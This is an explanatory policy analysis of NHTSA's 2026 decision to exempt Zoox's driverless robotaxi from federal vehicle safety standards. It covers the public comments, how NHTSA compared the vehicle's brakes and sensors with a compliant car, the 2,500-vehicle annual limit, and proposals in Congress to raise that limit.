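The September notice, NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2025), announced the application but did not request comments. NHTSA first wanted more information on the vehicle's design, its ADS and how Zoox would operate it. More than half of the total time had passed before the public could formally respond. The comment period lasted 30 days, and NHTSA then took another 112 to reach and publish its decision. NHTSA held no hearing because the regulations do not provide for one, but any interested person can ask in writing to discuss an application informally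 with an NHTSA official.

In June 2025, two months before Zoox applied, NHTSA announced changes that it expected to cut review times "from years to months", as CBT News reported. The Zoox case met that goal, but companies new to NHTSA may wait longer, because the agency already knew Zoox's vehicle well from its investigation and the demonstration exemption.

Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its material confidential, so the docket (the public file for the case) contains redacted versions of the application, its appendices and the January answers, according to the agency. Zoox submitted nine appendices with the original application and more in January. The appendices listed by title in the docket include the owner's manual, the airbag label, training material for first responders, an emergency response guide and a rescue sheet. Zoox would have to show most of these to passengers or emergency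 crews anyway. The application's descriptions of the missing controls, the seating and the sensors were also public enough for one commenter to cite them by page.

The statute allows NHTSA to publish information from an application unless it concerns "a trade secret or other confidential information not relevant to the application". On one reading, this clause does not protect confidential material that is relevant to the application, such as a safety analysis. In practice, once a company requests confidentiality, NHTSA treats the material as confidential until it rules on the request. Commenters therefore had to assess Zoox's case without seeing all of it.

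### What the commenters asked for

NHTSA asked for comments on whether to grant the exemption and on what terms, and received about 120.

Business groups mostly wanted a quick approval. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that Zoox's application showed the vehicle met or exceeded the standards' performance requirements. Crenshaw asked for a timely decision and warned that the United States could lose its technological lead to China. Crenshaw also cited a Chamber study estimating that widespread use of autonomous passenger vehicles could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. Because that estimate assumes widespread use, it has little bearing on whether Zoox's vehicle is safe. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, and the R Street Institute also supported approval.

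MEMA, the vehicle suppliers' association, does not usually comment on individual exemptions, but it supported using them for vehicles like this one as long as the evidence showed equivalent or greater safety. It asked NHTSA to explain how the agency judges equivalence for unconventional vehicles, to use transparent and objective criteria, and to say how data from exempted fleets would be used in future rules. These requests were reasonable because Part 555 contains little about tests.

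Disability advocates made a different argument for approval, based on access to transportation. The American Council of the Blind's *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026) described the lack of accessible transportation as one of the greatest barriers to work, education and health care for people who cannot drive. Several of the council's members had tried the vehicle and given Zoox feedback. This argument bears on the public-interest finding and depends on disabled riders being able to use the service, not on the vehicle being safer than a car with a driver. The letter described the vehicle's potential to serve these riders.

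Labor unions opposed the application. In *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transportation unions, asked NHTSA to deny it and write enforceable standards for autonomous vehicles instead. The federation endorsed separate comments from three affiliates: the Transport Workers Union, the transportation division of the sheet metal and rail workers' union SMART, and the Service Employees International Union. It said Zoox had not adequately addressed how passengers would get out in an emergency, the conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely, or cybersecurity.

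If NHTSA did grant the exemption, the federation wanted strict conditions. Zoox would have to keep operational control of its vehicles at all times, report on its safety workforce, and get NHTSA's approval before changing where or how the vehicles operate. It could not market them to public transit agencies. It would also have to report any significant departure from expected performance, including each time a human had to intervene remotely.

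The federation also objected that the request went far beyond the narrow exemptions the Safety Act allows. The text of section 30113 offers little support for this objection, since it limits the number of vehicles and the length of an exemption but not how many standards it can cover. The federation's worry about precedent is more persuasive. It expected many more petitions if Zoox succeeded, and argued that the terms of this grant would become the de facto standard for autonomous vehicles. MEMA also wanted NHTSA to modernize its rules, but it saw exemptions as a way to gather the evidence for doing so. The two groups disagreed about whether companies should deploy these vehicles before the standards exist.

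### Nuro, General Motors and what Zoox did first

Nuro, the delivery company, was the first to get a Part 555 exemption for a vehicle with an automated driving system. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption for an Electric Vehicle* (2019) shows that it applied on the low-emission basis. When NHTSA granted the exemption in February 2020, it relied on both that basis and equivalent overall safety. Zoox was not the first company to receive an exemption based on equivalent overall safety, but Nuro's case was easier because the R2X was a low-speed vehicle that carried no occupants.

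General Motors applied twice for an exemption for a passenger vehicle and withdrew both applications before NHTSA ruled on them. The first, described in NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC*, was for an electric car with no steering wheel and sought relief from parts of 16 standards, twice as many as Zoox. General Motors filed it in 2018 and withdrew it in 2020, according to ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Seeks Public Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis*. Zoox probably needed relief from fewer standards partly because NHTSA revised its occupant protection standards in 2022, after that withdrawal. General Motors applied again in 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi developed with its subsidiary Cruise, and withdrew that application in October 2024.

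HOLON, another maker of automated vehicles, had an application pending with NHTSA when Zoox filed. PolicyRisk's *HOLON's Robot Car Seeks Safety Rule Skip* (2025) reported in September that the agency had reopened the comment period on HOLON's application.

The Zoox decision is the first Part 555 exemption for a vehicle that carries passengers, drives itself and has no manual controls, and the first federal exemption to let a company charge fares in one. Smart Cities Dive called it the agency's "first such exemption" for paid public rides, which is accurate if "such" refers to purpose-built robotaxis. Nuro had an exemption for a self-driving vehicle six years earlier, and Waymo was already charging for driverless rides in conventional cars that needed no exemption.

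### The July 2026 application guidance

NHTSA published its interim guidance for future applicants alongside the Zoox decision. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) gives two reasons why the agency's reviews of automated vehicles had taken so long. The agency had tried to write a single, fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, even though the ADS would keep changing. It had also repeatedly had to ask applicants for more information.

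To deal with the first problem, NHTSA plans to separate the decision to grant an exemption from the details of how the vehicles operate, which go into an Operational Authorization. The agency can revise this authorization as the technology develops, so it can judge an application on what the vehicle can do now without writing terms for everything it might do later. A company that wants to expand into a new city asks for a modified authorization, which is close to the prior approval that the transportation unions wanted. NHTSA posts each authorization in the public docket, but the guidance does not guarantee a comment period for these changes, so the public may have its only formal say when the first service area is still small.

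NHTSA began using this approach in June 2025 and handled Zoox's application under it. The written guidance is more useful to later applicants because it addresses the second problem, the repeated requests for information. It identifies the items the law requires and lists others that NHTSA has found helpful.

The longest part of that list concerns the ADS, which the regulation does not address. NHTSA suggests that applicants describe the roads, speeds and weather in which the system can operate, and what the vehicle does outside those limits. It asks for the distance the system has driven, with and without a human supervisor, and a list of any incidents that caused death or injury. It also asks how the company decides that the system is safe enough and whether any outside body has assessed it. Other questions cover braking distances, gaps in sensor coverage, software updates, and the number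 of remote assistants on duty for each vehicle.

The guidance does not have the force of law, apart from the statutes and regulations it cites, and NHTSA cannot reject an application as incomplete merely because it lacks the optional material. But the agency still has to find that the exemption is in the public interest, which would be difficult for a driverless vehicle without knowing how well it drives. Most applicants will probably treat the optional material as required. An applicant that NHTSA turns down may apply again with new information or arguments.

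If NHTSA thinks an application contains everything it needs, it can announce the application and ask for public comments in the same notice. Zoox's application required two notices, published 167 days apart.

Robomart will need two as well. It has applied to exempt a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board from several requirements of FMVSS No. 500, the standard that Nuro's R2X could not fully meet. NHTSA's *Notice of receipt of application for temporary exemption* says the agency will seek comments after an initial review. Robomart filed before the guidance came out, so it could not use the new list to prepare its application, but it can still use the list to anticipate NHTSA's questions.

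## How NHTSA judged the vehicle's safety

NHTSA granted the exemption after finding that the Zoox vehicle is at least as safe overall as a car that meets every federal safety standard. The finding is mostly about equipment, because no federal standard sets how well an automated driving system must drive. NHTSA wrote in the grant that it could not use an exemption decision to demand more than the standards require of a compliant car. Safety groups and unions think the finding leaves out how well the vehicle drives, which they consider most important in a car with no driver.

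### Comparing the vehicle with a compliant car

NHTSA considers what a piece of equipment does for safety in an ordinary car. If Zoox leaves that equipment out, something else in the vehicle has to do at least as much for safety. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* gives the example of a brake pedal, which lets a driver stop the car, so NHTSA needs to know whether the Zoox vehicle stops in the same distance or less. The vehicle suppliers' association, MEMA, read the statute in much the same way in its comment on the application, arguing that the law does not require strict compliance with equipment rules where another design is equally safe or safer.

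Some required equipment might make a driverless vehicle less safe. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes the risk that a passenger could press a brake pedal by accident and override the ADS. Crenshaw similarly argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that, without an exemption, controls meant for humans could interfere with the ADS. The concern is reasonable but limited, because Waymo already carries passengers in cars with working pedals, which shows that a company can manage the risk. Leaving out the pedal also would not improve safety if the vehicle took longer to stop.

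### The stopping-distance test without a pedal

Braking is the clearest example because FMVSS No. 135 sets numerical limits. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, on eCFR, defines stopping distance as the distance the car travels from when force is applied to the brake control until it stops. Besides the 70-meter limit from 100 km/h (62 mph) with cold brakes, at least one of two consecutive stops with hot brakes must take no more than 89 meters, according to Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International. The wheels may not lock for more than a tenth of a second above 15 km/h. Testers use a nearly level, high-grip surface in light wind, at 0 to 40 °C.

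None of those distances depends on a human foot, but the point at which measurement starts does. For vehicles without manual controls, NHTSA's June 2026 brake proposal would start the measurement when the ADS sends the electronic command to brake. According to another law firm's account, Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA regards the two starting points as functionally equivalent. The proposal is not law, and NHTSA may have assessed Zoox's brakes somewhat differently, but it shows how the agency thinks the test can work without a pedal.

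| Part of the test | Car with a pedal | Car without one, under the June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the measurement | Force reaches the pedal | The ADS sends the braking command |
| Strength of the braking input | 65 to 500 newtons on the pedal | An input that the manufacturer specifies |
| Limit from 100 km/h, cold brakes | 70 meters | 70 meters |
| Limit from 100 km/h, hot brakes | 89 meters | 89 meters |
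| Brake warning light | In clear view of the driver | Visible from every seat |

The starting point matters because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 meters every second, so a delay of a tenth of a second before the brakes act uses up 2.8 meters, or 4 percent of the 70 meters allowed. Even with no delay, stopping within 70 meters requires an average deceleration of at least 5.5 m/s², a little over half the acceleration of gravity. If the measurement began only when the brakes started to act, a manufacturer could fit slow electronics and still pass. Starting at the command includes any delay in the electronics, just as the existing definition includes the delay between pressing a pedal and the brakes responding.

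Deciding how strong the command should be is harder. Shete points out that the industry has not agreed on an electronic equivalent of a driver stamping on the brake pedal. The command could be a target rate of deceleration, a request for braking torque or a position for the device that moves the brakes. NHTSA would leave the choice to the manufacturer, which would have to show that its command represents an emergency stop. An outside laboratory could not run the test without the company's internal signal codes.

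That gives the manufacturer a good deal of influence over its own test, but the effect on stopping distance may be small. In older tests reported in *Consumer Braking Information*, NHTSA's testers aimed for a pedal force of 500 newtons and sometimes pressed about four times as hard. The extra force did not affect the stopping distance, because the antilock brakes kept the wheels from locking. A pedal-free vehicle with antilock brakes should behave similarly, because a braking command stronger than the one needed to activate them would not shorten the stop.

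Testing hot brakes is more awkward because brakes lose some grip as they heat up, and an automated controller that detects the car slowing too gently will raise the pressure by itself. Shete asks whether testers should leave this correction on or disable it to measure the hardware alone. A human driver also presses harder when the brakes fade, but the 500-newton limit restricts how much that can help in the test. Leaving the correction on seems the better choice, since it will also be on when the vehicle carries passengers, although a vehicle could then pass with brakes close to their limit.

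Zoox's own results are hard to judge from outside. The company has claimed shorter stopping distances, but neither NHTSA in its announcement of the exemption nor its administrator, Morrison, in his interview gave a figure in meters, and the public versions of Zoox's application are redacted. The vehicle can reach 75 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), so it is fast enough for a test from 62 mph.

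Even a very good result on the brake test would show only what happens after the command to brake. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says the brake proposal ensures that automated vehicles "can physically stop when commanded", while separate work deals with real-world driving. An ADS that notices a pedestrian one second late would travel another 28 meters at the test speed, two-fifths of the stopping distance allowed, and the vehicle would still pass. The test also excludes a human driver's reaction time, but states license human drivers, and no federal standard does the equivalent for an ADS. Sidley noted that NHTSA took no position in the proposal on how a passenger should be able to tell the vehicle to stop.

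On 20 June 2026, six weeks before the grant, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*. It then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. The brakes worked, but the ADS applied them too late to keep the vehicle out of the scene. A stopping-distance test would not have found that problem, nor would any of the other seven standards that NHTSA waived in part.

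### Mirrors and sensors

NHTSA can test Zoox's brakes separately from its automated driving system (ADS) by sending the brakes a command. It cannot test the replacement for mirrors separately, because the ADS and its sensors are that replacement. The agency can compare the areas that mirrors and sensors cover, and the sensors do much better on that measure because they cover every direction.

A mirror or sensor helps prevent a crash only if the driver or the software reacts. FMVSS No. 111 has never tested whether drivers look in their mirrors, so comparing the sensors' field of view with that of mirrors is a fair way to apply the standard as written. But this comparison is weaker evidence of safety than a stopping distance, which directly measures something the vehicle does.

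### What NHTSA said about its authority

Axios called the grant notice's short passage on this problem the most interesting part of the decision. NHTSA noted that "there are no performance requirements" for an ADS that takes over driving from a human, and that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding whether to grant an exemption.

If Zoox installed the same ADS in an ordinary car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, it could certify the car and put it on the road, subject to state law, without proving to any federal agency that the ADS drives well. Insurance Journal reported that a fully self-driving vehicle with the required human controls does not need NHTSA's approval. The statute compares the exempted vehicle with "nonexempt vehicles", which would include this hypothetical car. If NHTSA refused an exemption because the ADS was no better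 than the one in that car, it would be holding Zoox to a requirement that no other company has to meet.

TTD, the transportation union federation that opposed the application, interpreted the comparison differently, measuring Zoox's vehicle against "non-exempt, human-operated vehicles" (TTD, 2026). It said that without "comprehensive, transparent, and verifiable information" about its concerns, the application could not show equivalent safety and NHTSA should reject it. TTD's interpretation has some merit. The statute refers to the "overall" safety of a vehicle, nearly all the compliant cars on the road have human drivers, and a software failure can injure a passenger just as a brake failure can.

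The lack of manual controls also makes the Zoox vehicle less safe in one way. If the ADS failed in the imaginary converted car, a person could get into the driver's seat and move it out of the way, whereas Zoox's staff have to take control of its vehicle from outside. Because this difference is in the vehicles themselves, NHTSA can properly count it in the comparison without setting any standard for the ADS.

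The text still favors NHTSA's reading. The federal standards apply to vehicles, not drivers, and the agency had no agreed measure of driving ability to use. But the passage concerns only exemption decisions, so NHTSA keeps its power to write ADS standards and investigate dangerous defects. The passage also doesn't require the agency to approve every vehicle with good brakes, because the public-interest finding is a separate step. Axios concluded that exemption decisions must focus narrowly on vehicle performance and not on the overall safety of the self-driving technology. That describes the equivalence finding well, but it leaves out the public-interest part of the decision.

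### The ADS in the public-interest finding and the conditions

NHTSA asked Zoox follow-up questions about the ADS, among other subjects. In its March request for comments (Federal Register, 2026), NHTSA said it could set terms "that would ensure that the exemption is in the public interest" and let it oversee how the vehicles operate. The agency could therefore find that an exemption with limits served the public interest, without having to find that it would do so however Zoox used the vehicles.

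In its official summary of the grant, NHTSA describes the equivalence finding in terms of the vehicle and the standards, and mentions the maturing of Zoox's ADS only when discussing oversight. Morrison made the same distinction in his interview. He said that the vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent requirements, then added that "we still want to make sure" the ADS "will operate appropriately", Claims Journal reported.

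Many of the conditions therefore concern driving rather than equipment. They include trained remote assistants, a ban on operating in bad weather, and regular reports on the automated driving system's performance, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. NHTSA has acknowledged that it seldom attached terms to this kind of exemption in the past.

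These conditions are in some tension with the statement about authority. A company running the same ADS in a compliant car would face no federal weather limit, so NHTSA is asking more of Zoox than of that company. The agency's legal justification is that section 30113 lets it grant an exemption "on terms" it considers appropriate, which NHTSA interprets as discretion to choose whatever terms help satisfy the required findings and further the purposes of the Safety Act. A rule about when a vehicle may operate also differs legally from a minimum score for its software, though in practice keeping the vehicle off the road in heavy rain still makes it safer.

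The conditions matter more because NHTSA has abandoned another way of examining these systems, a planned voluntary program called AV STEP, which it withdrew on 26 June 2026. Participating companies would have reported on their ADS operations in exchange for possible exemptions, and independent assessors would have helped judge safety. NHTSA concluded that few companies would take part. Crowell quotes the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, warning that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory. NHTSA would have learned little from a voluntary program that the industry did not want, but it now has no routine source of independent ADS assessments.

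### Whether Morrison and his critics disagree

Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected to the pace of NHTSA's decisions. She told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment of autonomous vehicles, "but there's no evidence yet that they're safe."

Morrison's claim and Chase's can both be true. Morrison is addressing whether Zoox's equipment performs as well as the equipment it replaces, while Chase is addressing whether self-driving vehicles are safe on public roads. A robotaxi could stop in 60 meters from 100 km/h and still fail to notice a cyclist. Morrison himself treats Chase's question as open, at least for Zoox, when he talks about making sure the ADS operates appropriately. The two disagree about timing. NHTSA is willing to let a limited number of vehicles carry paying passengers while it gathers evidence about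 their driving, but Chase thinks the evidence should come before a move toward mass deployment.

Chase's "no evidence" objection goes too far as a statement about the whole industry, but it is much stronger if it applies only to Zoox. A week before the Zoox decision, Claims Journal reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had found Waymo's vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. That finding applies only to Waymo's ADS in Waymo's cars. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time, and fatal crashes are so rare per mile that data from a fleet this size cannot establish whether it causes fewer of them than human drivers do.

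The unions' objection challenges the grant more directly, because they say the equivalence finding itself should cover the automated driving system. If they are right, NHTSA compared the wrong things. The unions also asked for a federal standard for how autonomous vehicles perform, which would be their remedy if NHTSA was right to leave the driving system out of the finding.

### The argument that the decision helps Tesla

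Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals, but the company has not asked for an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora who now co-leads the research firm AUTNMY AI, thinks NHTSA's statement will help Tesla self-certify the vehicle. Tesla's automated driving system (ADS), which critics have questioned heavily, relies on cameras alone. Grant told Axios that "ADS performance is not a central consideration of meeting the standards" and that NHTSA had now put this on the record. He thinks this removes the question of how well Tesla's ADS performs.

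Grant is right about the standards, but the statement changes less than this suggests. Self-certification never required a manufacturer to prove that its ADS drives well, because no standard covers that. Tesla's legal difficulty is with equipment. As Sidley pointed out, FMVSS No. 135 still requires a brake pedal until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days from 27 July at the request of the law firm Varnum, so the rule will take a little longer than planned.

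Zoox's history shows the risk of certifying too early. NHTSA inspectors found "multiple apparent noncompliances" in its vehicles. The agency's statement about ADS performance would not have prevented those findings, because the inspectors were looking at pedals, mirrors and glass. It also would not help Tesla now if the Cybercab lacked required equipment.

The decision could matter more once NHTSA changes the equipment rules, because Tesla could then certify a Cybercab without the review and conditions that come with an exemption. NHTSA could still investigate the vehicle for defects, and has said it will use that power against unsafe ADS behavior, but it would mostly act after problems appeared on the road.

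On 30 July, Claims Journal reported that Tesla had not outlined how it would get regulatory approval. As of 5 August 2026, Tesla had not applied for an exemption, and Axios considered it unlikely to apply now that Zoox had received one.

### The A2SCEND project

In the longer term, NHTSA plans to write standards for how autonomous vehicles drive. It will use data from A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia that it announced alongside the exemption. NHTSA says the project will inform a single national standard for autonomous vehicle safety and end the current patchwork of rules.

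The difficulty is partly legal, because federal safety standards have to be objective. In practice, this means that different testers should get the same result from the same test. A rule that a vehicle must stop within 70 meters from 100 km/h easily meets that requirement, but a rule that it must merge safely into heavy traffic does not, because the right action depends on what other road users do. A test with a fixed set of situations would be objective, but a company could train its ADS to handle those situations, and the system could still do worse in others.

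Congress has considered a different approach for trucks and other commercial vehicles. A draft bill released in May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that a vehicle with an ADS is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. According to Baker Donelson, the safety case would cover how the company tested the system, where and when the vehicle can operate, and how it detects pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. This information is much closer to what Chase and the unions want to know. The drawback is that competent reviewers could disagree about whether the argument is convincing.

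NHTSA said it set the reporting conditions to collect data for a national standard, according to Baker Donelson, so Zoox will supply some of the evidence for one. The timetable looks tight, however. Morrison told Reuters that he expects the first federal ADS standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, about six months before A2SCEND is due to end. To meet that date, NHTSA would have to propose a standard, take comments and issue the final rule before the project finished.

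## The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year

Congress wrote the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year into section 30113, and NHTSA cannot waive it, however safe it finds a vehicle to be. For now the limit hardly affects Zoox, which had 105 vehicles in July 2026. It matters more to companies that want to mass-produce vehicles without human controls, and members of Congress have tried several times to raise the limit.

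### What section 30113(d) requires

Subsection (d) sets two numerical limits. For an exemption based on economic hardship, NHTSA must determine that the manufacturer produced no more than 10,000 vehicles in total in its most recent year. For the other three bases, it must determine that the exemption will cover sales of no more than 2,500 vehicles in the United States in any 12-month period. Zoox applied on the basis of equivalent overall safety, so it is subject to the 2,500-vehicle limit.

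Eligibility for a hardship exemption depends on a company's total past production, including vehicles that met the standards, but there is no limit on how many exempted vehicles may follow. The 2,500 limit counts only exempted vehicles and applies regardless of the company's size. General Motors, which builds millions of cars a year, is too big to claim hardship but could still receive an exemption for 2,500 robotaxis a year.

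Zoox is small enough to pass both tests. If it could have proved hardship, a hardship exemption would have freed it from the 2,500-vehicle limit, at least until it had to pass the production test again for a renewal.

The words "only if" make the number a condition of eligibility. NHTSA can set terms for an exemption, but it can't use that power to admit an applicant that the statute excludes. Nothing else in section 30113 lets the agency raise the number, so only Congress can raise it. If Zoox went over the limit, the exemption wouldn't cover the extra vehicles, and the ordinary ban on non-compliant vehicles would apply to them.

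NHTSA can still reduce the limit's effect by rewriting a standard so that a driverless vehicle complies. The manufacturer then needs no exemption from that standard and faces no limit. Section 30114(a), which covers demonstrations, sets no numerical limit but does not suit a permanent taxi business.

### Whether the limit applies to each exemption or each manufacturer

Subsection (d) states the limit in terms of "the exemption", so on its face it applies to each exemption separately. Under this reading, a company with two quite different vehicles could apply for an exemption for each and deploy 2,500 of each in the same year. A 2017 House bill would have added a cap on the total across all of a manufacturer's exemptions, which suggests that its drafters saw no such cap in existing law.

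The reading is less convincing if a company splits one model between two applications to get 5,000 vehicles a year. Under Part 555, each applicant must state that it will sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in any 12-month period, and that wording makes no allowance for a second exemption. NHTSA could also refuse the second application, because it never has to grant an exemption.

There is no national cap on the combined number of exempt vehicles, so ten companies with one exemption each could together put 25,000 non-compliant vehicles on the road every year. The transportation unions that opposed Zoox's application expected many more petitions if it succeeded, and the limit would not prevent those petitions.

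### Counting vehicles that nobody buys

NHTSA counts the vehicles Zoox deploys toward the limit, even though the company keeps its robotaxis rather than selling them. Its March 2026 notice described Zoox's request as covering no more than 2,500 "exempted vehicles" in each 12-month period, which the company could "manufacture for sale, sell, or deploy". Carrier Management reported that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, also spoke of commercially deploying up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years.

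Zoox qualified for its exemption only because NHTSA treated commercial deployment as equivalent to selling. To be consistent, NHTSA should also count deployed vehicles as sold when it applies the limit. Otherwise a company could avoid the limit by renting out its vehicles or selling rides in them.

Nuro also planned to operate its delivery vehicles itself, and in 2020 NHTSA allowed it to produce and deploy no more than 5,000 of them over two years.

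It is less clear whether a vehicle counts toward the limit when Zoox builds it or when Zoox first deploys it. In the official summary of the grant, NHTSA allows Zoox "to manufacture and deploy commercially" its vehicle, and the two steps may be months apart. The difference would matter if Zoox built vehicles in one period and first deployed them in the next.

Whichever event NHTSA uses to count vehicles, it should happen only once for each vehicle. A car sold in 2026 is not sold again in 2027 just because its owner still drives it. Likewise, a robotaxi that Zoox deploys in the first year should not count toward the limit in the second. The limit therefore controls how many vehicles Zoox adds each year, not how many it has on the road. A cap of 2,500 on the whole fleet would be hard to reconcile with Morrison's description or the Nuro decision. Because the limit applies to additions, a robotaxi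 that replaces one scrapped after a crash also counts toward it.

### The arithmetic over two years

The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers a maximum of 5,000 vehicles, which Zoox can reach only by using its full allowance of 2,500 in both 12-month periods. The 5,000 in Transport Topics' headline, *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, is this two-year maximum.

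If Zoox builds and deploys 500 vehicles in the first year, it cannot carry the 2,000 unused places into the second year, when the limit is still 2,500. The most it could deploy under the exemption would then be 3,000.

| First year | Second year | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | Yes, if Zoox spaces them out |
| 500 | 2,500 | 3,000 | Yes; the other 2,000 places are lost |
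| 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 | No; the second year is 2,000 over |
| 2,500, all in the last six months | 2,500, all in the first six months | 5,000 | Only if NHTSA counts fixed years |

Whether the example in the last row of the table complies with the limit depends on what "any 12-month period" means. Zoox's request refers to each 12-month period "covered by the exemption", which suggests two fixed years. The word "any" in the statute suggests a stricter rule, under which Zoox could deploy no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 consecutive months. In the example, Zoox would deploy 5,000 vehicles within 12 consecutive months in the middle of the exemption. This would comply with the fixed-year rule but would be twice what the stricter rule allows.

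The stricter rule still permits 5,000 vehicles over two years if Zoox spreads them out. At a steady 208 a month, it would deploy 2,496 in any 12 months and 4,992 over the full term. But production is more likely to start slowly and speed up, in which case Zoox would lose much of its first-year allowance.

The limit applies to the number of vehicles Zoox adds each year, so its fleet could grow well beyond 2,500. If NHTSA kept renewing the exemption and each robotaxi lasted five years, Zoox could eventually have 12,500 on the road.

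### How the limit compares with actual fleets

The annual limit is almost 24 times the size of Zoox's fleet in July 2026. Zoox would have to add about 48 vehicles a week to reach it, so in the first year the company is more likely to run into production problems or a lack of operating permission than the federal limit.

That could change quickly. In June 2025 Zoox opened a 220,000-square-foot plant in California, its first for volume production, according to Just Auto. The company said the plant could assemble more than 10,000 robotaxis a year at full scale. At that rate Zoox would reach the annual limit in three months, and it could not legally deploy the other three-quarters of the plant's output in the United States unless NHTSA changed the standards or Congress changed the limit.

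Federal law doesn't limit how many robotaxis Waymo can add, because its cars keep their manual controls. Waymo already had about 3,000 in December 2025, judging by a recall that month of 3,067 vehicles. If Zoox used its whole allowance, it could pass that number early in its second year, but Waymo's fleet can keep growing in the meantime.

An exemption capped at 2,500 vehicles a year would be almost useless to Tesla. Elon Musk said in 2024 that Tesla aimed to build at least two million Cybercabs a year. At that rate, a factory running around the clock would produce 2,500 in about 11 hours. InsideEVs wrote that Tesla would need an approval similar to Zoox's for the Cybercab, but the limit gives the company a good reason to wait for new rules.

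### Where the number came from

The limit of 2,500 vehicles dates from October 1972. Congress had first allowed temporary exemptions in 1968, for manufacturers that built no more than 500 vehicles a year. The 1972 law replaced that provision with a broader one and also introduced the production test of 10,000 vehicles. When Congress reorganized the transportation statutes in 1994, it moved the provision to section 30113 and kept both numbers.

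Section 30113 does not explain why Congress chose 2,500 or link the number to any measure of risk. The limit is probably low because two of the three exemption bases it covers are for the development or field evaluation of a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, and a manufacturer can run a field trial with a few thousand vehicles.

That reasoning fits the basis for Zoox's exemption less well. An exemption for equivalent overall safety does not have to involve a trial, and NHTSA grants it only after finding that the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one. The limit is better explained here as a way to stop exemptions from replacing the standards. Congress expects a company that wants to sell a vehicle in large numbers to meet the same rules as other manufacturers or persuade NHTSA to change them.

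### The 2017 bills

The most successful attempt to raise the limit was the SELF DRIVE Act of 2017, which the House passed by voice vote that September. It would have allowed 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second, and 100,000 in each of the third and fourth. Manufacturers would have had to give NHTSA information on every crash involving an exempted vehicle. The bill would also have barred exemptions from crashworthiness standards, which protect people during a crash, until NHTSA had written a rule on how companies should assess the safety of these vehicles.

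A Senate committee approved its own version, the AV START Act, with lower limits of 15,000 vehicles in the first year, 40,000 in the second and 80,000 in the third. The bill would have required manufacturers to send the government safety evaluation reports. The full Senate never voted on it, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

Both bills would have raised the limit in stages, giving NHTSA some time to notice problems while fleets were still fairly small. But the increases followed a fixed schedule, so a manufacturer would not have had to show good results in the first year to qualify for the higher limit in the second.

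### The proposal for 90,000 vehicles

The next serious proposal was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The version that a subcommittee forwarded on 10 February would have replaced "2,500 vehicles" with "90,000 vehicles" and left the rest of the statutory sentence unchanged. That would have multiplied the annual limit by 36 without settling how NHTSA should count vehicles that a company never sells.

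The bill would also have let exemptions last up to five years. One exemption could then have covered 450,000 vehicles, compared with 5,000 today. The new limit would have applied to any vehicle exempted on the three capped bases, whether or not it could drive itself.

The subcommittee attached few safeguards to this increase. The bill would have given NHTSA a year to issue guidance on how manufacturers could demonstrate equivalent safety, including through "performance-based or risk-based assessments". Its section on exemptions, unlike the 2017 House bill's, contained no staged increase and no new duty to report crashes. NHTSA could still have required reporting as a condition of an exemption, as it did with Zoox.

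The deadline for decisions would have made this riskier. The bill would have treated a complete application as approved if NHTSA did not decide on it within a year, unless the agency had explained in writing how it was incomplete. NHTSA took 343 days to decide on Zoox's application, so it would have met the deadline by about three weeks. It might have missed the deadline if it had been handling several applications at once. A company could then have received permission for up to 90,000 vehicles a year without any finding that they were safe.

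The proposal seems to have disappeared in May. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), a replacement text dated 19 May, has no section on general exemptions in its table of contents. Two days later, the full committee approved the amended bill by 48 votes to 1 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), an article for the law firm Holland & Knight, confirmed that the committee had left out any major provisions on autonomous vehicles.

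Some later summaries still describe the February version. The midyear review by the law firm Covington (2026) lists a one-year deadline for exemption decisions among the bill's provisions, but the committee appears to have removed the section containing that deadline.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

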